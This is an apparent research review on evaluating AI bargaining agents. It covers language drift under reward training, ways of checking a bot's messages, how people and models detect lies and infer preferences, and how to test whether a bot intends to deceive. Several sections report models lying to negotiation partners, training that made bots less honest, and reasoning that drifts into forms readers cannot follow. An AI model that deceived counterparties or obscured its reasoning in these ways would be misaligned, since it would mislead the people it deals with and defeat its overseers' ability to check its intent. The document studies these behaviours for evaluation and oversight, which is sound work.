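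Cao and colleagues then trained a program to guess the players' values from the messages, with chance accuracy at about 20%. With self-interested pairs, it correctly guessed 21% of the first player's values and 25% of the second's. With cooperative pairs, it correctly guessed 26% of the first player's and 81% of the second's. The second player had apparently learned to report its values, and the first used them to work out the split. The same test on the garbled lines from 2017 would have shown whether they carried any information about the bots' values.

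The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes similar negative results for self-interested agents in another kind of game. Cao and colleagues suspect that they got their own result partly because their game is a one-off, since a player who will meet the same partner again could punish a misleading message.

These results show how little a selfish reward may do to keep messages informative, though they don't mean that a bot that already writes English will lose it, since these networks had to build a language from nothing. In Facebook's game, bots had to put their offers into words, because they had no other way to arrange matching records. Many newer systems, including Bergemann and colleagues', send formal offers and free messages separately. When Cao and colleagues' self-interested networks could use both, they reached 87% of the best joint value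 by relying on the offers. So a bot in such a system could keep making good deals while its messages became meaningless.

### Reward training in today's language models

Large language models start with far better English than the bots of 2017, but training for reward can still change how they write. The clearest recent evidence concerns the reasoning that models write before giving an answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reviews several cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from 2025, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for this made the text more readable but lowered performance. Jose found in 2025 that leading models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. Removing it made their results considerably worse, so the models seem to have been using it.

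Drift can also appear in text that users see. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, only owners can merge.

In their own experiment, Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems. They trained some copies to imitate worked solutions and rewarded others only for correct final answers. They then cut each piece of reasoning off at various points and had three outside models guess which answer it was leading to. The outside models didn't see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning.

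The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow than the ones trained by imitation, even among versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen. In one example, a reward-trained model had to work out the price of a dog's grooming after a discount. It wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and still got the correct answer, $70.

Sullivan and Koller think the difference between models depends on how new the task is to each one. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn more. This is plausible, but it rests on one dataset and a single contrasting model, and Qwen may differ from Llama and Gemma for other reasons.

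Copies of Llama or Gemma trained for reward from different random starting points were also worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. A second model trained the same way may therefore interpret the first one's reasoning poorly.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. The result is weaker than it sounds because of how they measure drift:

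drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model text)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it becomes infinite if people sometimes write something that the model never would. A model that reasoned in perfect English and always answered correctly would therefore count as infinitely drifted, because people sometimes answer incorrectly. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, humanlike reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a model that reached the right answer from it must be using the words differently. But the theorem doesn't establish that readable reasoning has to reduce accuracy, and their experiments didn't test this. In the translation games, some methods that preserved English also improved performance.

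A bargaining bot's reasoning is probably at greater risk of drifting in meaning than its messages. Liu and colleagues' system removes the buyer's reasoning before the seller sees the turn, so no partner has to understand it, while the messages go to a seller that still reads ordinary English. Even so, trained bargainers' messages have visibly changed. For example, vocabulary narrowed in Liao and colleagues' games, and Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller leaked commands into its messages. The main 2026 training studies didn't test whether people would understand the trained bots' messages the same way.

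### Three checks on a bot's messages

The easiest check is the perplexity of the bot's messages under a language model that had no part in its training. This reverses the 2017 measurement of how well the bot predicted human messages. The evaluator should compare the perplexity of the bot's messages before and after training, and also compare it with that of messages from people playing the same game. A sharp rise suggests broken grammar or strange wording, but perplexity alone can't establish that a message makes sense in context. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the message "democracy is a political system", which is supposed to mean two elephants and a lion.

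Next, the evaluator can give the conversation to a listener that never trained with the bot. In the hats game, the listener would read the messages and fill in who gets what, and the evaluator would compare its answer with the split the bot recorded. The bot's usual partner should do the same task. If training improves the usual partner's accuracy but not the outside listener's, the pair has probably developed a private code. Using several unrelated models as outside listeners reduces the risk that one model's quirks skew the result. None of them should later train with the bot.

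The most direct check is to have people read a conversation up to one of the bot's messages and write down, in their own words, what the bot has agreed to and what it is proposing. The evaluator then compares these paraphrases with the bot's next formal offer or recorded deal. Suppose a partner asks for all the hats and the bot replies, "Deal, I'll take the hats and you can have the rest." If readers write that the bot has accepted the partner's offer, but the bot then records the hats as its own, that is a mismatch. People misunderstand each other too, so the evaluator needs the mismatch rate for human-written messages as a baseline.

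A mismatch can also come from a bluff. If a buyer writes that it can only pay $35 and later pays $40, the paraphrases won't match its final offer, even though its words still have their ordinary meaning. The evaluator can tell a bluff from drift by comparing how people and the trained partner respond to the message. A bluff depends on the partner taking the words at face value, so if both treat $35 as the buyer's limit, drift is an unlikely explanation.

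## How well people and models read a bargainer's intent

A message can use words in their ordinary sense and still mislead readers about what the bargainer wants or plans to do. To measure how often readers get this wrong, researchers need a source other than the conversation for the right answer. Some assign the players' private values, while others have players mark their own lies or record their plans before they start talking. In these experiments, readers usually beat chance at working out what a bargainer wants, but barely beat it at spotting lies.

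### Expecting the other side to want the opposite

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found in two studies that most people begin a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who learned otherwise mostly did so in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more. But a substantial number of people never noticed when both sides wanted exactly the same thing, and settled for something worse.

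In *Judgment tasks and biases* (1990), the same two researchers analysed what negotiators said while thinking aloud. They concluded that a wrong first belief does not necessarily hurt a negotiator who drops it early.

*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Thompson in which the parties negotiated eight issues and had identical preferences on two of them. Even so, 39% of pairs missed the shared best outcome on at least one of those two. For example, an employee who wants more training may wrongly assume that management wants to provide less, and so ask for too little. Even the pairs who found the shared outcome often thought they had beaten the other side on that issue, so a good deal doesn't show that the parties understood each other. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments on agreements that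 miss a shared best outcome, so the problem isn't limited to one simulation.

Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, found that neutral observers were more likely to detect compatible interests than the negotiators were. Having to account for their judgements made neutral observers more accurate but partisan observers less accurate. Partisans who didn't have to account for their judgements were the most confident. All the observers remembered the videotaped negotiation about equally well, so they must have interpreted it differently. A developer reading transcripts of their own bot is probably closer to a partisan than to a neutral observer.

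Bargainers also misjudge how well others can read them. *The illusion of transparency in negotiations* (Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec, 2003) reports experiments in which people who tried to hide their preferences thought they had given away more than they had. Experienced negotiators who tried to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could identify those preferences. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a bargainer's own account of how clear its messages were.

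### Spotting lies

People are poor at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged statements without training or special aids. On average, these people were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

At these rates, a reader's judgments would be nearly useless on a transcript with few lies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are lies. A reader with average accuracy would catch about 24 of them but also flag about 370 honest messages as lies, so only 6% of the flagged messages would be lies. People who expect few lies probably flag fewer messages, but they also miss more of the lies.

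It may be especially hard to tell whether a bargainer is honest. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an honest buyer with a tight budget, who has a strong motive to be believed, may look deceptive. They also found that people tend to regard whoever they are interacting with as honest.

Researchers disagree about whether some people are much better at detecting lies than others. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that O'Sullivan and Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists and police officers who were skilled at it. Bond and DePaulo dispute this, having analysed 142 earlier studies and corrected for the small number of judgements in a typical test. An evaluator who hires an expert to read transcripts should first test that expert on messages already known to be true or false.

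### A game in which players mark their own lies

The board game Diplomacy is a good source of such messages. Players talk privately, then submit their moves, and they don't have to keep their promises. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues published a collection of twelve games in which players marked whether each message they sent contained a lie, and flagged the messages they received that they suspected were lies.

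Lies were rare in these games. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used the collection to test automated lie detection, and its test sample of 1,000 messages contained 80 lies. A program that called every message in that sample honest would be right 92% of the time while catching no lies, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a lie detector. The share of a reader's accusations that are correct is a more useful measure, and later games made it possible to check this for people.

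Those games involved Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022. Cicero planned its moves, then used a language model to write messages based on the plan. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But the original evaluation focused on whether Cicero won, which doesn't show how people understood its messages.

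Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining places. The players knew a bot was taking part. They marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies, and entered their planned moves before each round of talks. A program then translated promises in the messages into moves and checked whether the sender had made those moves.

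| Messages | Suspected of being lies | Promised a move the sender didn't make |
|---|---|---|
| From Cicero to people | 14.4% of 6,960 | 0.76% |
| From people to people | 7.1% of 2,276 | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke promises about half as often. The second comparison is rough because a program identified the broken promises. In a check, only 51% of those it flagged were real, and it found 71% of those that existed. It also missed broader deceptions, such as when a person agreed to an alliance with Cicero and then deceived it, because the agreement named no particular move to check. A broken promise may not be a lie, since a player may change plans after making it. The figures are good evidence that people's suspicions didn't match who broke promises, but they don't prove that Cicero was more honest.

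For messages between people, the researchers could compare the suspicions with the senders' own labels. People sent one another 45 deliberate lies and marked 162 messages as suspicious, but only five of the marked messages were lies. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three. These players, recruited from Diplomacy forums, were therefore hardly better than chance at detecting one another's lies.

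Players may have suspected Cicero partly because they recognized it as a bot. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how well players could identify Cicero with an F-score, which is 1 if a player finds every bot without wrongly accusing any people. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. Players also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Dividing lies by messages sent gives a rate of about 5% for Cicero and 2% for people.

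People also followed Cicero's suggestions less often than each other's. When one person suggested a move that wasn't in another's recorded plan, the other person adopted it 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% when the suggestion came from Cicero. This could be because people distrusted Cicero or because its suggestions were less appealing.

### What people make of today's agents

The source of a proposal can change how people read it. Bazerman describes a 1990 experiment in which Americans judged an arms-reduction proposal. Of those who heard it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. Of those who thought the US president Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union.

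*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) studied the effect of an AI label with 2,234 people, about half of whom appeared to the others in their group as AI. Participants reported noticing the labels and, on average, changing their strategy moderately because of them (3.81 on a six-point scale). Since there were people behind both labels, participants were reacting to the label itself. However, these self-reports are weaker evidence than a change in their offers would be.

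Showing people an agent's reasoning might help them judge its intent more directly. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this with 290 people in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*. Some negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. Others talked to an agent with a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent whose product was unsuitable. The interface occasionally showed the agent's reasoning in most versions of the experiment and hid it in one.

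Whether the agent showed its reasoning influenced how positive people's experience was more than any other factor did. But a good experience isn't evidence that people understood the agent's goals, since a customer can enjoy talking to a sales agent that hides a product's drawbacks. To measure understanding, an evaluator would have to compare what people believed about the agent with what it concealed. Only about a fifth of the participants, some 58 people across five scenarios, used the version with hidden reasoning, so the effect in any one scenario is uncertain.

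Cohen and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. The simulated user's personality strongly affected the results. With real people, the agent's design mattered more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. So an evaluator can't assume that a simulated customer will interpret an agent the way a real one would.

### Models that deceive, and models that believe them

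Models bargaining with each other also tell lies and believe them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models haggle over goods such as a bag of rice when one side might know something the other didn't. A separate language model that could see all the facts judged the messages. The informed models were systematically dishonest and the uninformed ones were mildly credulous. The informed side's lies didn't win it better deals, so they are harder to detect from the scores. Training a bot for bargaining utility made it both stronger and less honest, so a reader may have more lies to catch after training.

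The judge had an easier task than an ordinary reader because it could check a claim about the rice against the facts. Someone who has only the messages must infer a lie from how the bargainer talks. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) studied this kind of inference in Mafia, a game in which a secret minority of players pretends to belong to the majority. Attempts to identify the secret players from transcripts were consistently less accurate for 35 games between models than for games between people.

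This doesn't necessarily mean that the models were better liars. To find the secret players, a reader has to notice how they differ from the honest ones, and copies of a model may all sound alike whatever their roles. Pretending to be someone else is also different from overstating a price limit. Still, the result suggests that a method that works on human transcripts may not work equally well on a bot's.

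### 160 negotiations with a known answer

The most detailed test of how well models infer each other's preferences comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*. They built 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supply contract with five issues and five possible outcomes for each issue. Both sides had 100 points to gain, divided differently among the issues:

- The sides gave different weights to two issues, so each could gain by giving way on one in return for the other.
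- They had directly opposed interests on another issue, which mattered equally to both.
- They wanted the same outcome on a fourth, the compatible issue.
- Neither cared much about the remaining issue.

There are five issues with five possible outcomes each, which makes 3,125 possible deals. The researchers scored all of them, so they knew which were Pareto-optimal and what the highest joint value was. Each side could walk away and receive 30% of its maximum value.

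Models from two families played each scenario four times. The researchers swapped which family took which side, and told the agents either that they had to describe their priorities truthfully or that they could misrepresent them. Of the 160 negotiations, 96.2% ended in a deal, after about six turns on average. The agents followed the required format every time.

The deals were poor. Only one of the 154 (0.7%) was Pareto-optimal. On average, the agents lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and they missed the best outcome on the compatible issue in 76.6% of deals. Dishonesty doesn't explain much of this, because the average loss was 19.5% when the agents were told to be truthful and 21.6% when they could mislead, a difference within the margin of error.

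Li and colleagues compared these deals with a package drawn at random from all those that both sides would accept:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents recovered a little joint value but did no better than chance at finding a Pareto-optimal deal or noticing when they wanted the same outcome. They look worse than the people in Thompson's simulation, 61% of whom found the shared outcome on both compatible issues. But the games had different rules, and nobody has reported how people would do in these 40 scenarios.

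### The same transcript, read from different seats

To find out what the agents could have learned from each other, Li and colleagues had a model answer questions about fixed transcripts of the negotiations. In each test, the model saw the transcript, the list of issues and one side's private points table, then estimated the other side's priorities and walk-away value and which issues were compatible. The researchers ran 2,880 tests, nine for each side of each negotiation, and changed one condition at a time.

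| Reader's situation | Named the top priority | Identified the compatible issue |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed as the negotiator | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| Addressed as an outsider | 53.8% | 35.0% |
| Outsider whose own points match the partner's | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Outsider whose own points are reversed | 51.6% | 35.3% |
| Partner's messages made assertive | 52.5% | 36.2% |
| Partner's messages made accommodating | 47.2% | 39.4% |
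| Partner described as senior | 52.8% | 34.1% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% | 34.1% |

The reader named the top priority 51.2% of the time. A random guess among the five issues would be right 20% of the time, so the reader clearly learned something from the conversation. It was much less reliable at judging how far the other side could be pushed. Its estimates of the walk-away value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, enough to make a feasible deal look impossible.

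The reader's own points had the largest effect. The reader was outside the negotiation, so its points gave no information about what the partner in the transcript wanted. Yet with the same messages and offers, it correctly named the partner's top priority 15 percentage points more often when its own points matched the partner's than when they were reversed. Li and colleagues call this projection, meaning that the reader relies on its own preferences where the evidence is unclear. When those preferences happen to match the partner's, the reader gets the right answer and seems to have understood the partner.

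Almost all of the difference came from the matching condition. Reversing the points lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points from the ordinary outsider's 53.8%. This may be because the two negotiators never had the same top priority, so a reader with ordinary points was already projecting the wrong priority. The reader was no better at identifying the compatible issue when its points matched. Projection seems to have more effect on its estimate of how much the partner cares about an issue than on its estimate of which outcome the partner wants.

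Wording mattered less. A model rewrote the partner's messages in an assertive or accommodating tone, while a program kept the offers identical. The reader named the partner's top priority 5.3 percentage points more often when the tone was assertive. Li and colleagues suggest that firmer statements show more clearly what someone wants.

Calling the partner senior or junior did not change how often the reader got the top priority right, but the reader estimated that a senior partner would insist on about one more point than a junior one. This effect is small compared with that of Gorbachev's name, but seniority is a much milder cue than being a Cold War enemy.

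Li and colleagues conclude that taking part in a negotiation gives no advantage in reading the partner, since the negotiator's and outsider's results were too close to tell apart. Their test can't establish much about this, because one model answered every question, including those about negotiations in which a model from the other family had taken part. The "negotiator" had only been told it was the negotiator and had no memory beyond the transcript, so its lack of a clear advantage is unsurprising.

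### Confidence, and guessing what the partner guessed

Readers' confidence barely helped identify their mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.537 when they named the right top priority and 0.520 when they didn't. All the confidence ratings fell between 0.35 and 0.65, so keeping only the highly confident answers would leave none to evaluate.

Li and colleagues also had the reader take the role of one negotiator and say what the partner thought that negotiator's top priority was. The answer matched the guess the partner reported separately 72.5% of the time, though that guess was right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models are better at tracking what a conversation suggests than at inferring the preferences behind it.

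A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the same model supplied both the partner's guess and the prediction of it, after reading the same transcript. Two readings by one model will tend to agree, even when both are wrong. A test with different models in the two roles would show how much of the 72.5% reflects an understanding of the partner.

The reader seemed to overestimate how clear the negotiators had been. In 68.8% of cases, it assumed that the partner had identified the negotiator's real top priority, but the partner guessed correctly in 51.2%. Van Boven and colleagues found the same kind of error in people.

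Deals were only slightly better when the reader inferred the other side's preferences more accurately. Li and colleagues split the negotiations at the median for this accuracy. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half found the best outcome on the compatible issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the less accurate half. The researchers measured accuracy after the negotiations and didn't vary it, so it may not have caused these differences. The small gap in joint value is consistent with Cosentino and colleagues' finding that car buyers and sellers often knew the other side's priorities but didn't get concessions in return for their own.

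Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are synthetic and unusually regular, and that they tested only two model families and one reader. Another reader might project less or give more useful confidence ratings. The reader's answers may also differ from whatever guided the original agents' offers. The finding that the deals were poor is firmer because it doesn't depend on those answers.

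### Readers that calculate

A program can estimate preferences more systematically by listing the possibilities and updating the probability of each after every turn. The older programs based these updates only on offers. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) also uses what the parties say.

Each hypothesis in their program describes how much a party cares about every issue and which outcomes it prefers. When the party makes an offer and sends a message, the program updates its belief in each hypothesis:

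new belief ∝ old belief × P(offer | hypothesis) × P(message | hypothesis)

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. To judge an offer, the program assumes that parties concede gradually, and favours hypotheses under which the offer is worth about what the party should be demanding by then. To judge a message, it has a language model extract a simple statement such as "this issue is important". The probability of that statement is the issue's share of the party's total weight under the hypothesis.

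Suppose the program has two hypotheses about a partner in the hats game. Hats make up 60% of the partner's total weight under the first and 20% under the second, and the program initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. If the partner writes that hats are important, the probability of the first rises to 75%. If the partner then asks mainly for books, an offer twice as likely under the second hypothesis, the probability of the first falls to 60%. The program records how much the message and the offer each changed its estimate.

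Konishi and colleagues tested the program in a simulated negotiation over building a sports facility. Six parties, all played by GPT-4.1, had to settle five issues, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The researchers ran each method 500 times. The errors below are for the leading party's estimates of the others' scores. The last column gives the results when all six parties used the method.

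| Method | Average squared error | Final deal acceptable to all six |
|---|---|---|
| No separate estimate | none | 37% |
| Offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Language model only | 163 | 32% |
| Offers and talk together | 159 | 62% |

Adding talk to the offers clearly reduced the error on average, but not for every party. For the mayor, the error rose from 112 to 159. For the environmental party, it fell from 324 to 201, but the language model alone did better, at 129. The best method therefore depends on the party, which an evaluator could not tell from the average alone.

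The combined method was barely more accurate than the language model alone, yet it led to unanimous deals nearly twice as often. Konishi and colleagues suggest this is because its errors were more balanced across the parties. That can't explain much of the gap, because the errors ranged from 99 to 217 with the combined method and from 96 to 238 with the language model alone. The program also updates its estimates consistently from one round to the next, which may matter more, but the experiment didn't isolate this.

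The main benefit for someone reading transcripts is that the program's assumptions are explicit. One is that the parties are broadly truthful, which would be a serious mistake with the dishonest bargainers in *Used Car Salesbots?*. If a partner who wants books keeps praising the hats, the program will count each remark as evidence that the partner wants hats. Konishi and colleagues propose, but have not tested, giving messages less weight when they conflict with the offers. This would catch a bargainer whose offers reveal its real preferences, but not one whose offers also ask for hats so that it can trade them for books later.

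The program also assumes that an offer and its message are independent evidence, given the partner's preferences. A partner that asks for three hats and writes "I want the hats" may have provided only one piece of information, but the program counts it twice. Its estimate can then become too certain, even when the partner is telling the truth.

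## Testing what strategy lies behind a transcript

Readers often work out what a bargainer wants, but even a reader who knows both sides' private values may be unable to tell why a bot sent a particular message. In the best-known case, the 2017 experiment, Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They had found numerous conversations in which a bot first showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if compromising. They print one of these conversations and don't say how many they found.

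### A demand for worthless books

The pool in that conversation held four books, two hats and a ball, with these values:

| | Each book | Each hat | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bot had both self-play training and rollouts. It opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball wasn't going to give them anything. The bot then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 points and the person 6. Their total of 16 is the highest the pool allows, because every item went to the side that valued it more.

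Lewis and colleagues interpret the bot as asking for the books so that it could give them up later. But the bot never claimed that the books were worth anything to it, and its later statement that it needed the hats was true. The only false statement in the conversation is the person's, since the ball was worth 2 points to them, as much as a hat. The person may have been bluffing, misread the screen, or meant that 2 points was too little to bother with. We can't determine which from the point values.

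To show that the opening deceived the person, an evaluator would need to know whether they came to believe that the bot wanted the books, and whether that belief made them more willing to give up the hats. Nobody asked the person about either. They might well have accepted the final split if it had been the opening offer, since 6 points was also the average score in the recorded human negotiations.

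### Other rules that produce the same words

A planned feint is one strategy that fits. The bot would expect the person to give more in return for a concession that looked costly, and would ask for the books in order to have something to concede. At least two simpler strategies fit just as well:

- The bot has a habit of demanding nearly everything and retreating when the other side refuses. It would have asked for the books whatever they were worth.
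- The bot copied an opening that people used, and training kept the line because it tended to come before good scores. In one of the human conversations that Lewis and colleagues print, a worker opened in just this way, by asking for all the books and hats and offering the ball.

If anything, the paper's other examples support the explanation that the bot copied its opening. The paper prints three conversations between people and this type of bot, and in all three the bot's first message claims everything except the balls. In one of the other two, a book was worth 6 points to the bot, a hat 4 and the three balls nothing. A bot that always feigned interest in worthless items would have asked for the balls, but this one offered them in its first sentence. In the third conversation, the bot valued every item and said it would take the books and hats. Three conversations that the researchers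 picked as illustrations can't settle the matter, and a bot could feint in some games and not in others. But they show that a reader who has seen only one conversation can easily mistake a stock phrase for a deliberate strategy.

Rollouts, which pick the message with the best average score in simulated endings, could also have selected the line without representing what the person believed. Here is how that might have gone, with invented scores:

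| Candidate opening | Points in five simulated endings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the hats and offer the rest | 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 8 |
| Ask for everything but the ball | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 | 9 |

The program sends the second message after comparing two averages, without estimating what the partner thinks the books are worth to the bot. The network that writes the simulated partner's replies receives the bot's values and the conversation so far, but not the partner's values. The averages here also differ by only one ending, so the program could have chosen the larger demand by luck.

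Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a skill that requires hypothesising about the other side's beliefs. The conversation is no evidence that the bot could do that, but none of this proves that the network had no representation of its partner. Predicting people's replies well might require one, and it could be somewhere in the network's internal numbers.

### How far one conversation moves the odds

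A small calculation shows why one conversation reveals so little about a bot's strategy. Suppose the evaluator first gives each of the three strategies a probability of one third, then writes down how often a bot following each strategy would behave in certain ways. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Original values: asks for everything but the ball | Ball worth the most to the bot: still offers the ball | Every item worth something: asks for nearly everything |
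|---|---|---|---|
| Planned feint | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Habit of large demands | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Copied opening | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last column assumes that a feinting bot with nothing worthless to give away will more often ask just for what it wants.

To update, the evaluator multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance of the observed behaviour under that strategy, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The printed conversation hardly changes the probabilities, which are now 33% for the feint, 28% for the habit and 39% for the copied opening.

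Now suppose the evaluator runs ten games in which the ball is the bot's most valuable item, and the bot offers it in one of them. In another ten games, every item is worth something, and the bot asks for nearly everything in eight of them. The probability of the habit rises to more than 99%, the probability of the feint falls to about 0.6%, and the copied opening is almost ruled out.

Most of the evidence comes from changing the items' values. A hundred repeats of the original game would typically favour the correct explanation, whether the feint or the habit, by only 7 or 8 to 1. The ten games in which every item had some value favoured the habit over the feint by about 200 to 1.

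The conclusion depends on the table's predictions being right. A feinting bot might also make large demands when every item has some value, and then its last entry would be 80%, the same as the habit's. These games could not tell the two apart, however many were run. The evaluator should write the table before running the games, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a feinting bot would have done whatever the bot did.

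### Why behaviour alone can't reveal intent

Two theoretical results explain why the problem goes beyond this one bot. The first concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and whose message affects what the receiver does. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in. For example, buyers with budgets between $30 and $40 might all say that money is tight. A buyer with $31 and a buyer with $39 then send the same words, so even a skilled reader can't tell them apart.

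Sobel and Crawford show that messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if the interests are identical. If they are completely opposed, every equilibrium is worth the same to both sides as one in which the messages carry no information. Dividing books and hats falls between these extremes, so one would expect rational players to reveal something but not everything. However, the 2017 bots weren't in equilibrium with any other player, so the theory can't show how much their messages revealed.

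The second result is more troubling for anyone who wants to know what a bot is after. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward, which scores what it does, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any reward whatsoever, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. All of these descriptions therefore predict every word that the 2017 bot wrote:

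- It wants points and plans reasonably well.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- It wants to send exactly the messages that it sends.
- It wants to lose points and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the silly ones, because the simplest descriptions include the fixed script, and the agent that wants to lose is about as simple as the sensible one. Watching the bot in more games doesn't help either, since their argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

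This limits what an evaluator can learn about intent much more than about strategy. With enough varied games, an evaluator can get a good picture of the rule a bot follows, and needs only that rule to predict its behaviour. To say what the bot was trying to achieve, the evaluator has to add an assumption, such as that the bot acts roughly as if it wants the points it was trained to win. That assumption is reasonable for the 2017 bots, because the researchers chose their reward. It is less safe for a language model with a bargaining prompt, because its training rewarded many other things.

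### What a controlled game rules out

An evaluator who sets up the game can rule out many possibilities. In the printed conversation, for example, the bot's values had to be whole numbers that made the full pool worth 10 points, and only 12 lists of values meet those conditions.

The deal alone doesn't identify the right list, because the final split has the highest joint value under four of the 12, if ties count. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) makes the same point about language models playing this game. Claude 3 Opus had the best results even though it was fairly imprecise about its opponent's values, which the paper explains by the fact that different values can lead to the same best allocation. But the paper also found that the agents tended to rule out more of the possible values as the negotiation went on, usually without discarding the true ones.

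Formal offers make a bot's strategy easier to test because a program can read them exactly, and repeated games show which habits are stable. *TERMS-Bench* had 13 language models haggle with six kinds of scripted partner, then sorted the models into five styles, such as anchoring high and holding firm, anchoring high and then conceding, or accepting readily. Each model kept the same style with every kind of partner, and the differences between models were much larger than each model's variation across partners.

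A model's style in games where a deal is possible doesn't necessarily predict whether it will keep to its price limit when no deal is possible. GLM-5.1 held firm in the first kind of game but sometimes broke its own limit in the second, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly when a deal was possible and kept to its limit when one wasn't. The styles also describe patterns of offers without explaining them. A model could hold firm because it had worked out that doing so gets better deals, or because it holds firm in every negotiation.

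### Changing the private values

The first test is to rerun the game with different private values and everything else unchanged. For the 2017 pool, the evaluator could try all 12 lists of values. Because the bot samples its words, each list needs many openings, perhaps a hundred. One list makes the ball worth all 10 points, and if the bot still opened by offering the ball, it would be reciting a phrase.

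This test shows which inputs the rule responds to. Liang and Xu did something similar when they varied several features of their supply-contract game at once. The patience levels announced to the agents accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of profit that these features explained. The buyer's private knowledge of demand, the models' capability and who went first together accounted for the other 10%. The division of profit therefore revealed very little about the buyer's private information.

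### Muting or replacing the messages

Next, the evaluator can remove messages, or swap one for another, and see whether the deals change. In the 2017 game, an evaluator could replace the bot's opening request for the books with a direct request for the hats, then compare average scores over many games. If the scores were just as high with the direct request, asking for the books gave the bot no advantage, whatever its reason for asking.

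When Liang and Xu limited their agents to numerical offers, the agreement rate and the share of the best possible joint profit each fell by less than three percentage points, and negotiations took slightly longer. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they split the profit, so an evaluator can probably learn most of their strategy from the offers. The other four split the profit differently when they couldn't send messages, so their messages must have affected the split.

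This test measures a message's effect, which may differ from its purpose, since an attempt to mislead can fail and a stock phrase can work by accident.

### Swapping the partner

Changing the bot's negotiating partner is a better test of what the bot intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intent that an evaluator can test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

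To apply this definition to the books, the evaluator would guarantee that the partner gives up both hats as soon as the bot asks for them. If the bot uses rollouts, its simulated partner would need the same change. If the bot then stopped asking for the books, it had been asking for them to get the hats, but if it continued, the request was more likely a habit. In the invented rollout scores above, this change would raise both averages to 10, so the bot would no longer prefer the larger demand. By this definition, the bot could intend to get the hats without any idea of what the person believed.

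Intent to deceive needs a further test, because a deceptive bot is trying to give its partner a false belief. The evaluator could show the partner the bot's values, including that the books are worthless to it, and tell the bot that the partner has seen them. A bot that had asked for the books to mislead its partner would then have no reason to keep asking for them.

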